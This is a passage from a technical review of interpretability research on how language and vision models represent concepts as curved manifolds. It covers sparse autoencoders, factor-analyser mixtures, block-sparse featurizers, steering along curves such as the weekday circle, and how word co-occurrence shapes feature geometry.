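| Cosines between features | 0 | 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 | 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 |

All three versions reconstruct the circle perfectly. In the captured version, the angle between the two features carries no information about days, but their strengths together trace the week in order. In the other two versions, the angles between features follow the order of the days, but they are the same in both versions, so they can't be used to tell whether each feature represents one day or three.

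Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition under which capture is guaranteed. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, k of the dictionary's directions span that subspace, and the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold to within a small error. If every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, those k directions alone reconstruct every point with an error of the same order. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. A dictionary with a feature pointing at each weekday breaks the condition, because neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that selects directions one at a time, and it doesn't show that training will find k directions that span the subspace.

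### Why training favours many pieces

A penalty on feature strengths encourages an autoencoder to split a circle into separate features. Two features at right angles must each have a strength of 0.71 to represent the point halfway between them on a circle of radius 1, for a total of 1.41. A single feature pointing directly at that point needs a strength of only 1.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle and found that adding features kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens of them. They worried that a large dictionary might use its capacity to divide a few common manifolds ever more finely instead of learning rarer concepts. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million features learned only 3 million of the concepts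 in the data.

That outcome depends on how quickly the benefit of extra features declines. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, extra features soon stopped helping and the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape. The weekday circle in GPT-2 also varied in radius, so real circles may be less of a problem than ideal ones. They leave open how often large autoencoders waste features like this.

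### A test with 48 known shapes

To test sparse autoencoders on data with known structure, Bhalla and colleagues constructed 48 manifolds: six variants each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled them to the same typical size and placed each in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of a random point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The autoencoders had 512 features and kept between 3 and 25 active at a time.

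To measure capture, the researchers chose the few features whose directions best matched a manifold and checked how much of the manifold's variance those features alone could reconstruct. For a circle, two features should be enough. Scores peaked when the autoencoder kept about four features active. With fewer active, unrelated manifolds shared features, while with many more, redundant features responded to each point, as in dilution.

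The peak at four is puzzling because the eight kinds of shape occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four at once should take about ten active features. With only four active, each manifold gets one on average, which is too few to capture a circle fully. In the same experiment, the statistical method that Bhalla and colleagues use to group features recovered the manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 features active, which fits this arithmetic better.

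The test is also easier in one respect than working with a real language model. The 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, so they could all fit into the 128-dimensional space without sharing any. They do overlap because their orientations are random, but a language model presumably has to store far more concepts than could fit without overlapping.

### Diluted manifolds in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's layer-19 activations: the standard one with a sparsity penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which averages the limit on active features over many inputs) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and the main analysis used only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the activations' variance.

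No small group of features captured a manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers allowed more features, and levelled off only when there were many more features than dimensions the manifold occupied. Individual features covered overlapping stretches of the curves. On the years helix, some responded to years with the same final digit and others to years in a particular decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a similar example from the temperature curve, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responds at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader couldn't tell from either that the two features belong to a single scale.

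Part of the excess may arise because the 420 weekday prompts also varied the time of day, which needs its own directions. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that, in similar prompts, clock time accounted for the largest principal component of Llama's activations, which was almost at right angles to the weekday plane. An autoencoder that captured the weekdays with two features would still need others to rebuild these activations, and would score worse on the test for using them. Prompts that differ only in the day would be a fairer test.

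The manifolds seem to be more stable than the features that represent them. Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that the decoder directions matched poorly, as did the features' activity on random text. But the patterns of activity agreed closely on inputs from a single manifold. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' suggestion that many unstable features are alternative descriptions of the same subspace.

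### Grouping features by when they are active

If a manifold is spread over many features, one has to find out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues look for pairs whose activity is linked, either because they tend to be active together or because they exclude each other. They record each feature as s_i = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

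p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i).

The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly features i and j are linked after controlling for all the other features, and it is zero if the two are independent given the others. Suppose "invoice" and "quarterly" are often active together only because both go with a business feature. Their raw activity is correlated, but their coupling is close to zero.

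Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, because all their features are active together. Shattered ones should produce negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture. The method looks for groups of features with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's activity is confined to a few dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared this approach with four simpler measures. They took the three features that best represented each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and calculated the similarity of every pair. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, and so did the conditional probability that one feature is active given that another is. Decoder cosines and correlations between feature strengths did not separate them.

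These nine features are a small sample. A perfect grouping is unlikely to be luck, since there are 280 ways to divide nine items into three groups of three, but sorting nine hand-picked features is much easier than finding them among 33,000. Conditional probability worked as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary.

The failure of cosines seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday and month circles by using cosines to cluster features. The results may differ because the studies examined different numbers of features. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine below 0.5. If each of the seven days has a feature, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and the links join the whole circle. With only three features, say for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the cosines are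 −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90, so no links remain. The method would also miss a captured circle, because the circle's two features are at right angles. Cosine clustering can therefore find finely divided manifolds, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

Activity is also limited as evidence of which features belong to the same concept. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would coincide only once in 100 million tokens. If the features for Monday and Thursday are that rare, it takes an enormous amount of text to show that they exclude each other. Features can also be directly linked without belonging to the same concept, as those for "Monday" and "morning" might be.

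The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole Llama dictionary. It also found an unexpected group that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues regard the grouping as a workaround until there are better tools, such as autoencoders whose basic units are blocks of directions.

### Steering along the curve

Once the curve is known, one can measure distances along it without using the features that represent it. Bhalla and colleagues averaged Llama's activations for neighbouring values of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and moved an activation gradually from one average to the next. The probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly, and for temperature the model's description went through words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot". They give examples but don't measure how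 reliably this works.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report measurements from a similar experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Distances between days along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

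Some of this agreement is expected because both curves pass through the days in calendar order. If the days are about evenly spaced, the distance between two days along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. Two curves through the same days in an arbitrary shared order could also give a high correlation, and fitting such curves would show how much the calendar order adds.

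The steering experiment is more informative. In the ideal circle above, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and far from every day. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along straight lines, the probability jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Steering along the curve made the model favour the intermediate days in order. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to those the model produces naturally than straight-line steering did. But the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that those days appear on the way.

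They also worked backwards, starting from a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve better than a straight line (for weekdays, an R² of 0.77 against 0.42). Since the search didn't require the activations to stay on the curve, this is stronger evidence that the curve's shape matters for the output.

### What lies between two weekdays

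In mathematics, a manifold is continuous, so a weekday manifold would include points between Wednesday and Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and adopt the strict definition only as a working assumption.

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the weekday circle is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equal step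 in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

Steering also has a different effect when it starts early in the network. Wurgaft and colleagues changed activations at layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday, then changed quickly on the way to the next. In Llama, moving along the circle affected later activations 3.7 times as strongly between weekdays as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, it was only 1.12 in Llama and close to 1 in GPT-2 XL.

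Uncertainty about the day doesn't seem to fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became equally likely, but stayed in line with one day or the other. This pattern was clear for days two or three steps apart, but for neighbouring days the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

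Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. With this shift removed, the activations formed seven distinct groups. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. The circle still reflects the order of the days and could come from correlations in the training text, but a point halfway between two days need not mean anything.

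The gaps may not be completely empty, though. These excerpts all ended in the name of a day, so they couldn't have revealed anything like the "weekend" that Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday. Days of the week are also an unusually hard case for continuity, because there are only seven of them. Temperature and colour have values in between, and when Bhalla and colleagues steered those concepts, the output changed smoothly. But they steered at layer 19, so an experiment that starts in an early layer could still find abrupt steps.

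## Decompositions into local regions and into blocks

Two newer methods start from parts with several dimensions rather than single directions. A mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own small subspace. A block-sparse featurizer represents an activation as a sum of active parts, as an autoencoder does, but each part is a block of directions. An activation belongs to one part in the first method but can combine several in the second, which affects what the distances between parts can mean.

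### Regions with their own subspaces

*From Directions to Regions*, by Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, fits mixtures of factor analysers to the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The model assumes that every activation comes from exactly one of K regions. An activation from region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

Here μ_k is the region's centroid, the columns of W_k are the main directions in which activations vary around it, z holds the coordinates along those directions, and ε is noise. The region is a cloud of points, wide along its subspace and thin in other directions. Its covariance is C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances. Rotating the columns of W_k within their subspace leaves the cloud unchanged, so the subspace is meaningful but its individual axes aren't.

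The assignment rule gives region k a share of responsibility for x:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j).

π_k is the proportion of all activations that come from region k, and N(x; μ_k, C_k) is the density of its cloud at x.

Suppose a plane has two equally common regions, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. Region A has its centroid at (2, 2) and W = (3, 0), so its variances along the two axes are 10 and 1. Region B has its centroid at (11, 3) and W = (0, 3), so its variances are 1 and 10. The activation (8, 3) more likely belongs to A, even though it is 6.1 away from A's centroid and 3 away from B's, because its offset from A, (6, 1), lies mostly in the direction in which A is wide. Dividing each squared coordinate of the offset by its variance and adding the results gives a score of 36/10 + 1/1 = 4.6 for A and 9/1 + 0/10 = 9 for B. The density falls as exp(−score/2),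 so A is about nine times as likely as B and its responsibility is 0.90. The best estimate of z in region A is 1.8, so the reconstruction from A is (2, 2) + 1.8 × (3, 0) = (7.4, 2), and the rest of the activation is treated as noise.

Shafran and colleagues used mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They started each mixture from k-means clusters, then trained it to maximize the likelihood of 100 million activations.

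### What neighbouring regions have in common

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose subspace separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Others were broad, such as one that covered film genres. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, labelled a sample of regions, using 25 typical contexts for each. Mixtures with more regions had more narrow ones, but Llama's regions stayed mostly broad even when there were 32,000. How close two activations are therefore seems to depend more on which token is present in Gemma and more on the topic in Llama. Shafran and colleagues suggest that architectural differences, such as how the models normalise activations, may partly explain this.

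They then tested whether regions with nearby centroids have related meanings. For 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, they gave GPT-5-mini typical contexts from the region and its three nearest neighbours, and had it count how many neighbours shared the region's main theme. At least one neighbour shared it for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36% and all three for 20%. One neighbourhood contained separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise.

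The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen regions. If matches were independent, any two random regions would have to share a theme 27% of the time for a group of three to include a match 61% of the time. All three would then match only about 2% of the time, compared with the 20% observed, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole result.

It is less clear that the neighbours share a meaning. The instructions allowed GPT-5-mini to count a dominant structural pattern as a theme, so two Gemma regions for the same token could match. Heap and colleagues found that untrained transformers preserve word identity too, so a mixture fitted to an untrained Gemma might also have many matching neighbours. Counting only neighbours with different tokens would give better evidence of semantic geometry.

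### Locating a variable

Shafran and colleagues used two tests from an interpretability benchmark to check whether the parts correspond to variables that the model uses. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, by patching the right components, without changing the others. The multiple-choice test concerns a variable that indicates the position of the correct answer.

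The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma and then Llama. For the sparse autoencoder and the mixture, a supervised search selected which learned components to patch. "Mask" applies the same kind of search to the original coordinates. DAS stands for distributed alignment search.

| Variable | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 / 74.0 | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 69.7 / 78.1 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
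| Language | 56.0 / 57.0 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 58.0 / 63.1 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 65.0 / 60.4 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Answer position | 77.9 / 74.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 82.1 / 75.0 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

In the last layers of both models, the autoencoder and the mask converge to nearly the same scores, about 51% for country and 55–56% for language. An intervention with no effect would probably get these scores just for leaving the other attributes unchanged, so they are a better baseline than zero. Against that baseline, even DAS does only moderately well on these two variables, and the autoencoder is barely better than no intervention.

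However, the mixtures had an advantage over the autoencoders because Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's own training prompts, while the autoencoders had learned their features from general text. These mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, were smaller than the ones described above.

Patching only the centroids in Gemma worked just as well on RAVEL (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country), but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. So a city's continent seems to depend on which region its activation is in, while the answer position depends on where the activation lies within a region.

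In a further control, a single factor analyser, with one centroid and one subspace for all activations, matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35% on multiple-choice answer position. RAVEL can therefore be solved either with regions alone or with a single subspace and no regions. Shafran and colleagues take the multiple-choice result as evidence that harder tasks require local structure. But principal components, which also apply to the whole space, came within 2.3 points of the mixture in Gemma and beat it in Llama. The single factor analyser may have failed because it had too few dimensions.

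### Steering, and the 96% figure

To steer with a region, one moves an activation part of the way to its centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k.

Shafran and colleagues did this for 250 regions per setting, starting from the prompt "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the region's theme. The centroids' median combined score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either. The centroids' texts were also somewhat less fluent, and using more regions brought no consistent gain.

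Moving the activation towards the centroid worked about twice as well as adding a multiple of the centroid to it (0.24 against 0.12 in a test on Gemma). This suggests that a centroid matters as a location rather than as a direction, but it doesn't show that the distances between centroids affect the model.

The study also reports that 96% of the mixture's decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This percentage is the total length of the interpretable vectors divided by the total length of all vectors in the decomposition. The sample of fifty activations per method is small, and, more seriously, the study used different tests for the two methods.

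A mixture splits an activation into a centroid and an offset. The centroid's description came from contexts typical of its region. For the offset, graduate students compared the activation's nearest neighbours within the region with the points farthest away, and judged whether the activation shared a concept with the neighbours. For each sparse feature, a language model judged whether an existing description from a public database fitted the context. A feature could fail because its description was poor, while the students could look for any concept that fitted the offset.

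Weighting by length also favours the mixture. If a centroid has length 10 and the offset has length 3, judging the centroid alone favourably gives a score of 77%. A centroid also includes any component that all activations share, which can be long and is unrelated to the region's theme. The figures show that a mixture gives a reader fewer things to interpret, but they don't show that its parts are three times as meaningful.

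### Blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) starts from the additive model, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few concept manifolds, and adds the assumption that each manifold lies in a small subspace. A dictionary should then contain subspaces, and each activation should use only a few of them.

Sparsity should apply to whole blocks rather than to single coordinates. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A penalty on each active coordinate counts once for Monday and twice for Tuesday, although both are equally good examples of a weekday. Rotating the axes would change which day gets the smaller penalty. A penalty on each active block is the same for every day. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) adds that if the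 coordinates could switch on separately, the block would break up into ordinary one-dimensional features.

Fel and colleagues also derive the penalty from probabilities. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V, and the activation contains noise of variance σ². The most probable explanation of an activation x then minimises

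½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p).

A rare concept costs more to switch on, but once it is on, all positions inside the ball cost the same. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so they built three approximations:

- The vanilla version has a separate encoder and decoder, and keeps the k blocks whose coordinates form the longest vectors.
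- The Grassmannian version makes the directions within each block orthonormal and uses the same directions, up to one overall scale, to encode and decode.
- The group lasso version shortens every block's vector by a learned amount and switches off blocks whose vectors are shorter than that.

All three allow negative coordinates. A ReLU would rule these out, so two directions at right angles could reach only a quarter of the weekday circle. Unlike the subspaces that Huang and Hahn obtain by rotating the whole space, blocks may overlap, so the dictionary can contain far more of them than would fit at right angles.

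### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested the methods on sums of four known shapes, much as Bhalla and colleagues had tested sparse autoencoders. They used 128 concepts, half of them line segments and half curved shapes, in 128 dimensions. The score is the share of a concept's variance that one matching block can reconstruct.

The three block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99 for a method given the true subspaces. A sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best directions for each concept as the concept had dimensions. The mixture of factor analysers scored 0.38.

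These figures show what each method can do in ideal conditions, since the data follow the block model exactly and the researchers reported each method at its best settings. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test with a fixed setting and got 0.77 for the Grassmannian version and 0.36 for an autoencoder. Grouping the autoencoder's features after training raised its score to 0.65. When some concepts tended to occur together, the grouped score fell to 0.59 while the Grassmannian version's stayed at 0.77, so learning the groups during training seems to help.

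Even under these conditions, blocks sometimes split a shape. In the ten dictionaries that Jerpelea and Ananthram trained from different random starts, most concepts occupied one block, but some were split between two that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Every concept fit into a single block in at least one run. Reducing the number of blocks to the number of concepts didn't prevent the splits. A selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

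They also saw the opposite error, in which one three-dimensional block held up to three unrelated line-shaped concepts. Concepts in the same block are therefore not always related in meaning, and when they are not, distances inside the block compare unrelated things.

### How many dimensions a visual concept needs

The concepts in real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues asked which dictionary describes the activations in the fewest bits. They used DINOv3, a vision model that produces an activation for each small patch of an image. The total includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the coordinates inside them, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They chose the tolerated error from a separate experiment, in which classification barely worsened until the degraded activations retained only about 80% of their variance.

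Blocks save the most bits on the first part, identifying which directions are active. Picking one of 1,000 three-direction blocks takes 10 bits, while picking any three of the 3,000 directions takes 32, because the three could come from anywhere in the dictionary. But larger blocks need more coordinates, so the savings stop at some block size.

For the Grassmannian version, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions, and these beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. For the vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three dimensions, so single directions were sometimes as good as any larger block. Fel and colleagues say description length changes little near the best size, and they trust the trend rather than the exact sizes. Their comparison also holds the number of active parts fixed, so three-dimensional blocks had three times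 as many active coordinates as single directions.

When they allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used about three. They suggest this reflects the three-dimensional scenes shown in the images. That explanation would give no reason to expect the same number in a language model.

### Curves, lighting and pretzels

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a family of neurons that each detect curves of a particular orientation. Sparse autoencoders reveal more of these detectors. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that was active for curves of every orientation. As they rotated a synthetic curve through 360°, the activation's component in the block traced a closed loop.

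The loop is more complicated than a circle. A wave that repeats once per full turn accounts for 59% of its variance, one that repeats twice for 18%, and one that repeats three times for 12%. If each wave traces a circle in its own plane, at right angles to the others, curves a quarter turn apart are 87% as far apart in the block as opposite curves, compared with 71% on a plain circle. Distance in the block still increases with the difference in orientation, but it levels off for large differences.

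Waves of this kind can fit any closed loop, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the faster ones could be noise. When they passed a plain circle with a matching amount of random noise through the same block, each faster wave accounted for only 0.04% of the variance, so noise can't explain the result. But a set of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations also produces faster waves, even if the network doesn't use those waves separately. The best sign that the second wave has its own role is that some known curve neurons respond equally to a curve and its 180° rotation, as a neuron that responded only to that wave would.

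To find blocks in DINOv3 that track lighting, the researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun, and ranked the blocks by how closely they followed the light. One block tracked brightness and another tracked cast shadows, whatever the object was. The researchers selected these two blocks for following the lighting, so the selection partly explains the good match. The match with brightness also involves only the length of the block's vector, a single number, so it doesn't show that brightness needs several dimensions.

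The arrangement inside other blocks is more relevant to semantic geometry. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a block for arches in which position in the subspace shifts smoothly from the bottom of an arch to its top, in both viaducts and churches. When they held a pretzel block at different points in its subspace, the image generator SDXL generated pretzels with different twists. Neighbouring points in blocks for hats and cups of coffee gave similar pictures. These are selected examples without a score, but they show that moving within a block can vary a concept without replacing it.

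Other results suggest that such clean examples aren't typical. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on DINOv3 and another vision model, CLIP, and found that most features were spread over several blocks. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, checked every block in DINOv3 dictionaries of 75 blocks. They paired images that strongly activated the same block and had language models judge whether the marked regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object part or a material. For vanilla blocks trained with object labels, 68% of the pairs shared one. Starting the blocks from labelled objects and making further changes to the training raised this to 93%. Some mixing is unsurprising when only 75 blocks have to cover everything in the photographs, and larger dictionaries may do better.

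### One region or a sum of blocks?

The mixture scores only 0.38 on synthetic data, despite its strong results on language models, because it treats every activation as a point in one region. A responsibility of 0.5 for each of two regions means that the activation is equally likely to have come from either one, not that it contains both concepts. The mixture also averages the two regions' reconstructions instead of adding them.

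A mixture can still approximate a sum by giving each combination its own region. With seven weekdays and five levels of temperature, it would need 35 regions, whereas a block method needs two blocks. In the synthetic data, four concepts out of 128 can combine in 10.7 million ways, far more than any mixture could cover. The low score was therefore almost inevitable, and it doesn't show whether real activations are sums. When Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's learned subspaces but added their contributions, the score rose to 0.88, though the procedure could include some further training.

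The distance between centroids also means something different under each assumption. If activations are sums, the region for hot Tuesdays lies near those for hot Wednesdays and mild Tuesdays. It shares a temperature with the first and a day with the second, but the distance combines differences in day and temperature into a single number. Much of the thematic similarity between neighbouring regions could arise in this way, even if the regions are not natural units of the model.

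Reconstruction gives mixed evidence about whether each real activation belongs to one region. Bhalla and colleagues found that a mixture explained about 55% of the variance of Llama's layer-19 activations, compared with at least 84% for their sparse autoencoders. Shafran and colleagues found that the largest mixtures had lower error than public autoencoders in two of four layers and 18–35% higher error in the other two. The studies used different layers and autoencoders. Also, a region with only ten directions would leave some error even if every activation belonged to one region.

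Gupta and colleagues found that all seven weekdays shift together, as one would expect if context adds its own component, and this favours sums. The mixture results also hint at sums, since Shafran and colleagues observed, though only qualitatively, that adding a region's directions to activations outside it often promoted the same subtheme.

Their mixtures would allow a more direct test. If activations are sums of concepts, the regions for hot Tuesdays and hot Wednesdays should vary in the same directions, because the same other concepts can be added to both. But if the geometry is local, the regions' subspaces should differ. One could distinguish the two cases by comparing the principal angles between the subspaces of many regions with those between random subspaces of matching variance.

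Even if activations in language models are sums, blocks of equal size may not suit them. Fel and colleagues suspect that their method would fit language poorly, because the structure of language may be hierarchical or unfold over time. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) tried a similar method on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, with a penalty that lets each block shrink to the number of dimensions it needs. In Mistral, one block held all twelve months in a ring in calendar order. The concept was still split across eight blocks that responded to the names of months, but this was fewer than the 77 features that responded in a sparse autoencoder. In GPT-2, the blocks showed less feature absorption than an autoencoder of matching size, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

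## Why related meanings lie close together

Researchers have used several kinds of decomposition to find months arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2, Mistral and Llama. The need to keep features readable doesn't explain these arrangements, so something else must bring related meanings together. One possible cause is the training text, where words with related meanings tend to appear together or in similar contexts.

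### Interference that helps

In the toy networks that introduced superposition, features mostly occurred independently of one another, which words don't. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the experiment with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of". For each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words occurred. The result is a "bag of words", a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that ignores order and repetition. An autoencoder had to compress each list f into m numbers and rebuild it:

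f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction for word i. For a single word, the formula becomes

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other words present. If words occurred independently, the best solution would keep the interference small and use a negative bᵢ to push what remains below zero, where the ReLU removes it. When words tend to occur together, the interference carries information about whether the word is present.

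Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always occur together, "algorithm" occurs independently of them, and the network has only two dimensions. It can represent both "December" and "Christmas" with the vector (0.71, 0) and "algorithm" with (0, 1). When "December" and "Christmas" are present, each adds 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both are reconstructed as 1. Three words therefore fit into two dimensions without loss. The two seasonal words have a cosine of 1 with each other and 0 with "algorithm". This looks like semantic structure, but it results only from using one dimension for two words that always occur together.

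The same thing happens in general if the ReLU is left out. The best WᵀW is then the projection onto the m principal components of the data with the most variance. If fᵢ is measured from its average and εᵢ = fᵢ − f̂ᵢ is the remaining error, rearranging the formula gives

interferenceᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ − εᵢ.

When the data vary in at most m directions, the error is zero, and the interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that the word's own short vector leaves out. Real text varies in more than m directions, so some error remains. The ReLU still helps suppress false positives, such as "Christmas" in a passage that mentions only December.

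This solution also needs smaller weights. The squares of all the weights in a projection add up to m, the number of dimensions. A solution that gives each word a vector of length one and filters out the interference has a total of about 1 per word. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals are 800 for the projection and about 10,000 for the alternative. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, should therefore favour the arrangement that follows correlations.

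### What the autoencoder learned from Wikipedia

With 200 dimensions, UMAP plots of the word directions showed clusters of verbs, proper names and sports terms. Within a science cluster, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller groups. As the argument about weights predicts, the clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They judged the clusters from plots, which can exaggerate them, and didn't report a clustering score.

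The months are better evidence. In WikiText, January occurs with February and December more often than with August. When the researchers applied principal component analysis to the raw data columns for the twelve months, without a network, the months already formed a circle in calendar order. The directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the ReLU was hardly necessary for them. This was unusual, since in a model with 800 dimensions a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

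Context can contribute a lot to how well the autoencoder reconstructs a word. Given "Beatles" alone, the autoencoder reconstructed almost none of the word, but in actual passages it reached an R² above 0.5. Interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

Clusters also appeared among words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3. It placed these words near related ones without storing enough information to recover whether each word was present. A concept's closeness to related concepts is therefore weak evidence that a network represents it accurately, because correlations with other words are enough to produce that closeness.

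As the autoencoder gained dimensions, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles with one another and stopped forming a circle, while those for the rarer Roman numerals were still in order. In this setting, semantic geometry is a by-product of compression, so it would not appear in a network with enough dimensions to give every word its own.

### Circles without correlations

Correlations can't be the whole explanation, because networks also form circles when their inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues account for this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is true, such as whether the current token is "cat". The task doesn't require "cat" to be near "dog", so such features form patterns only when they are correlated and space is limited. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear formula can read off, such as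 latitude. If a network stores both latitude and longitude this way, plotting cities by these two values produces a map, whether or not the cities occur together in the data.

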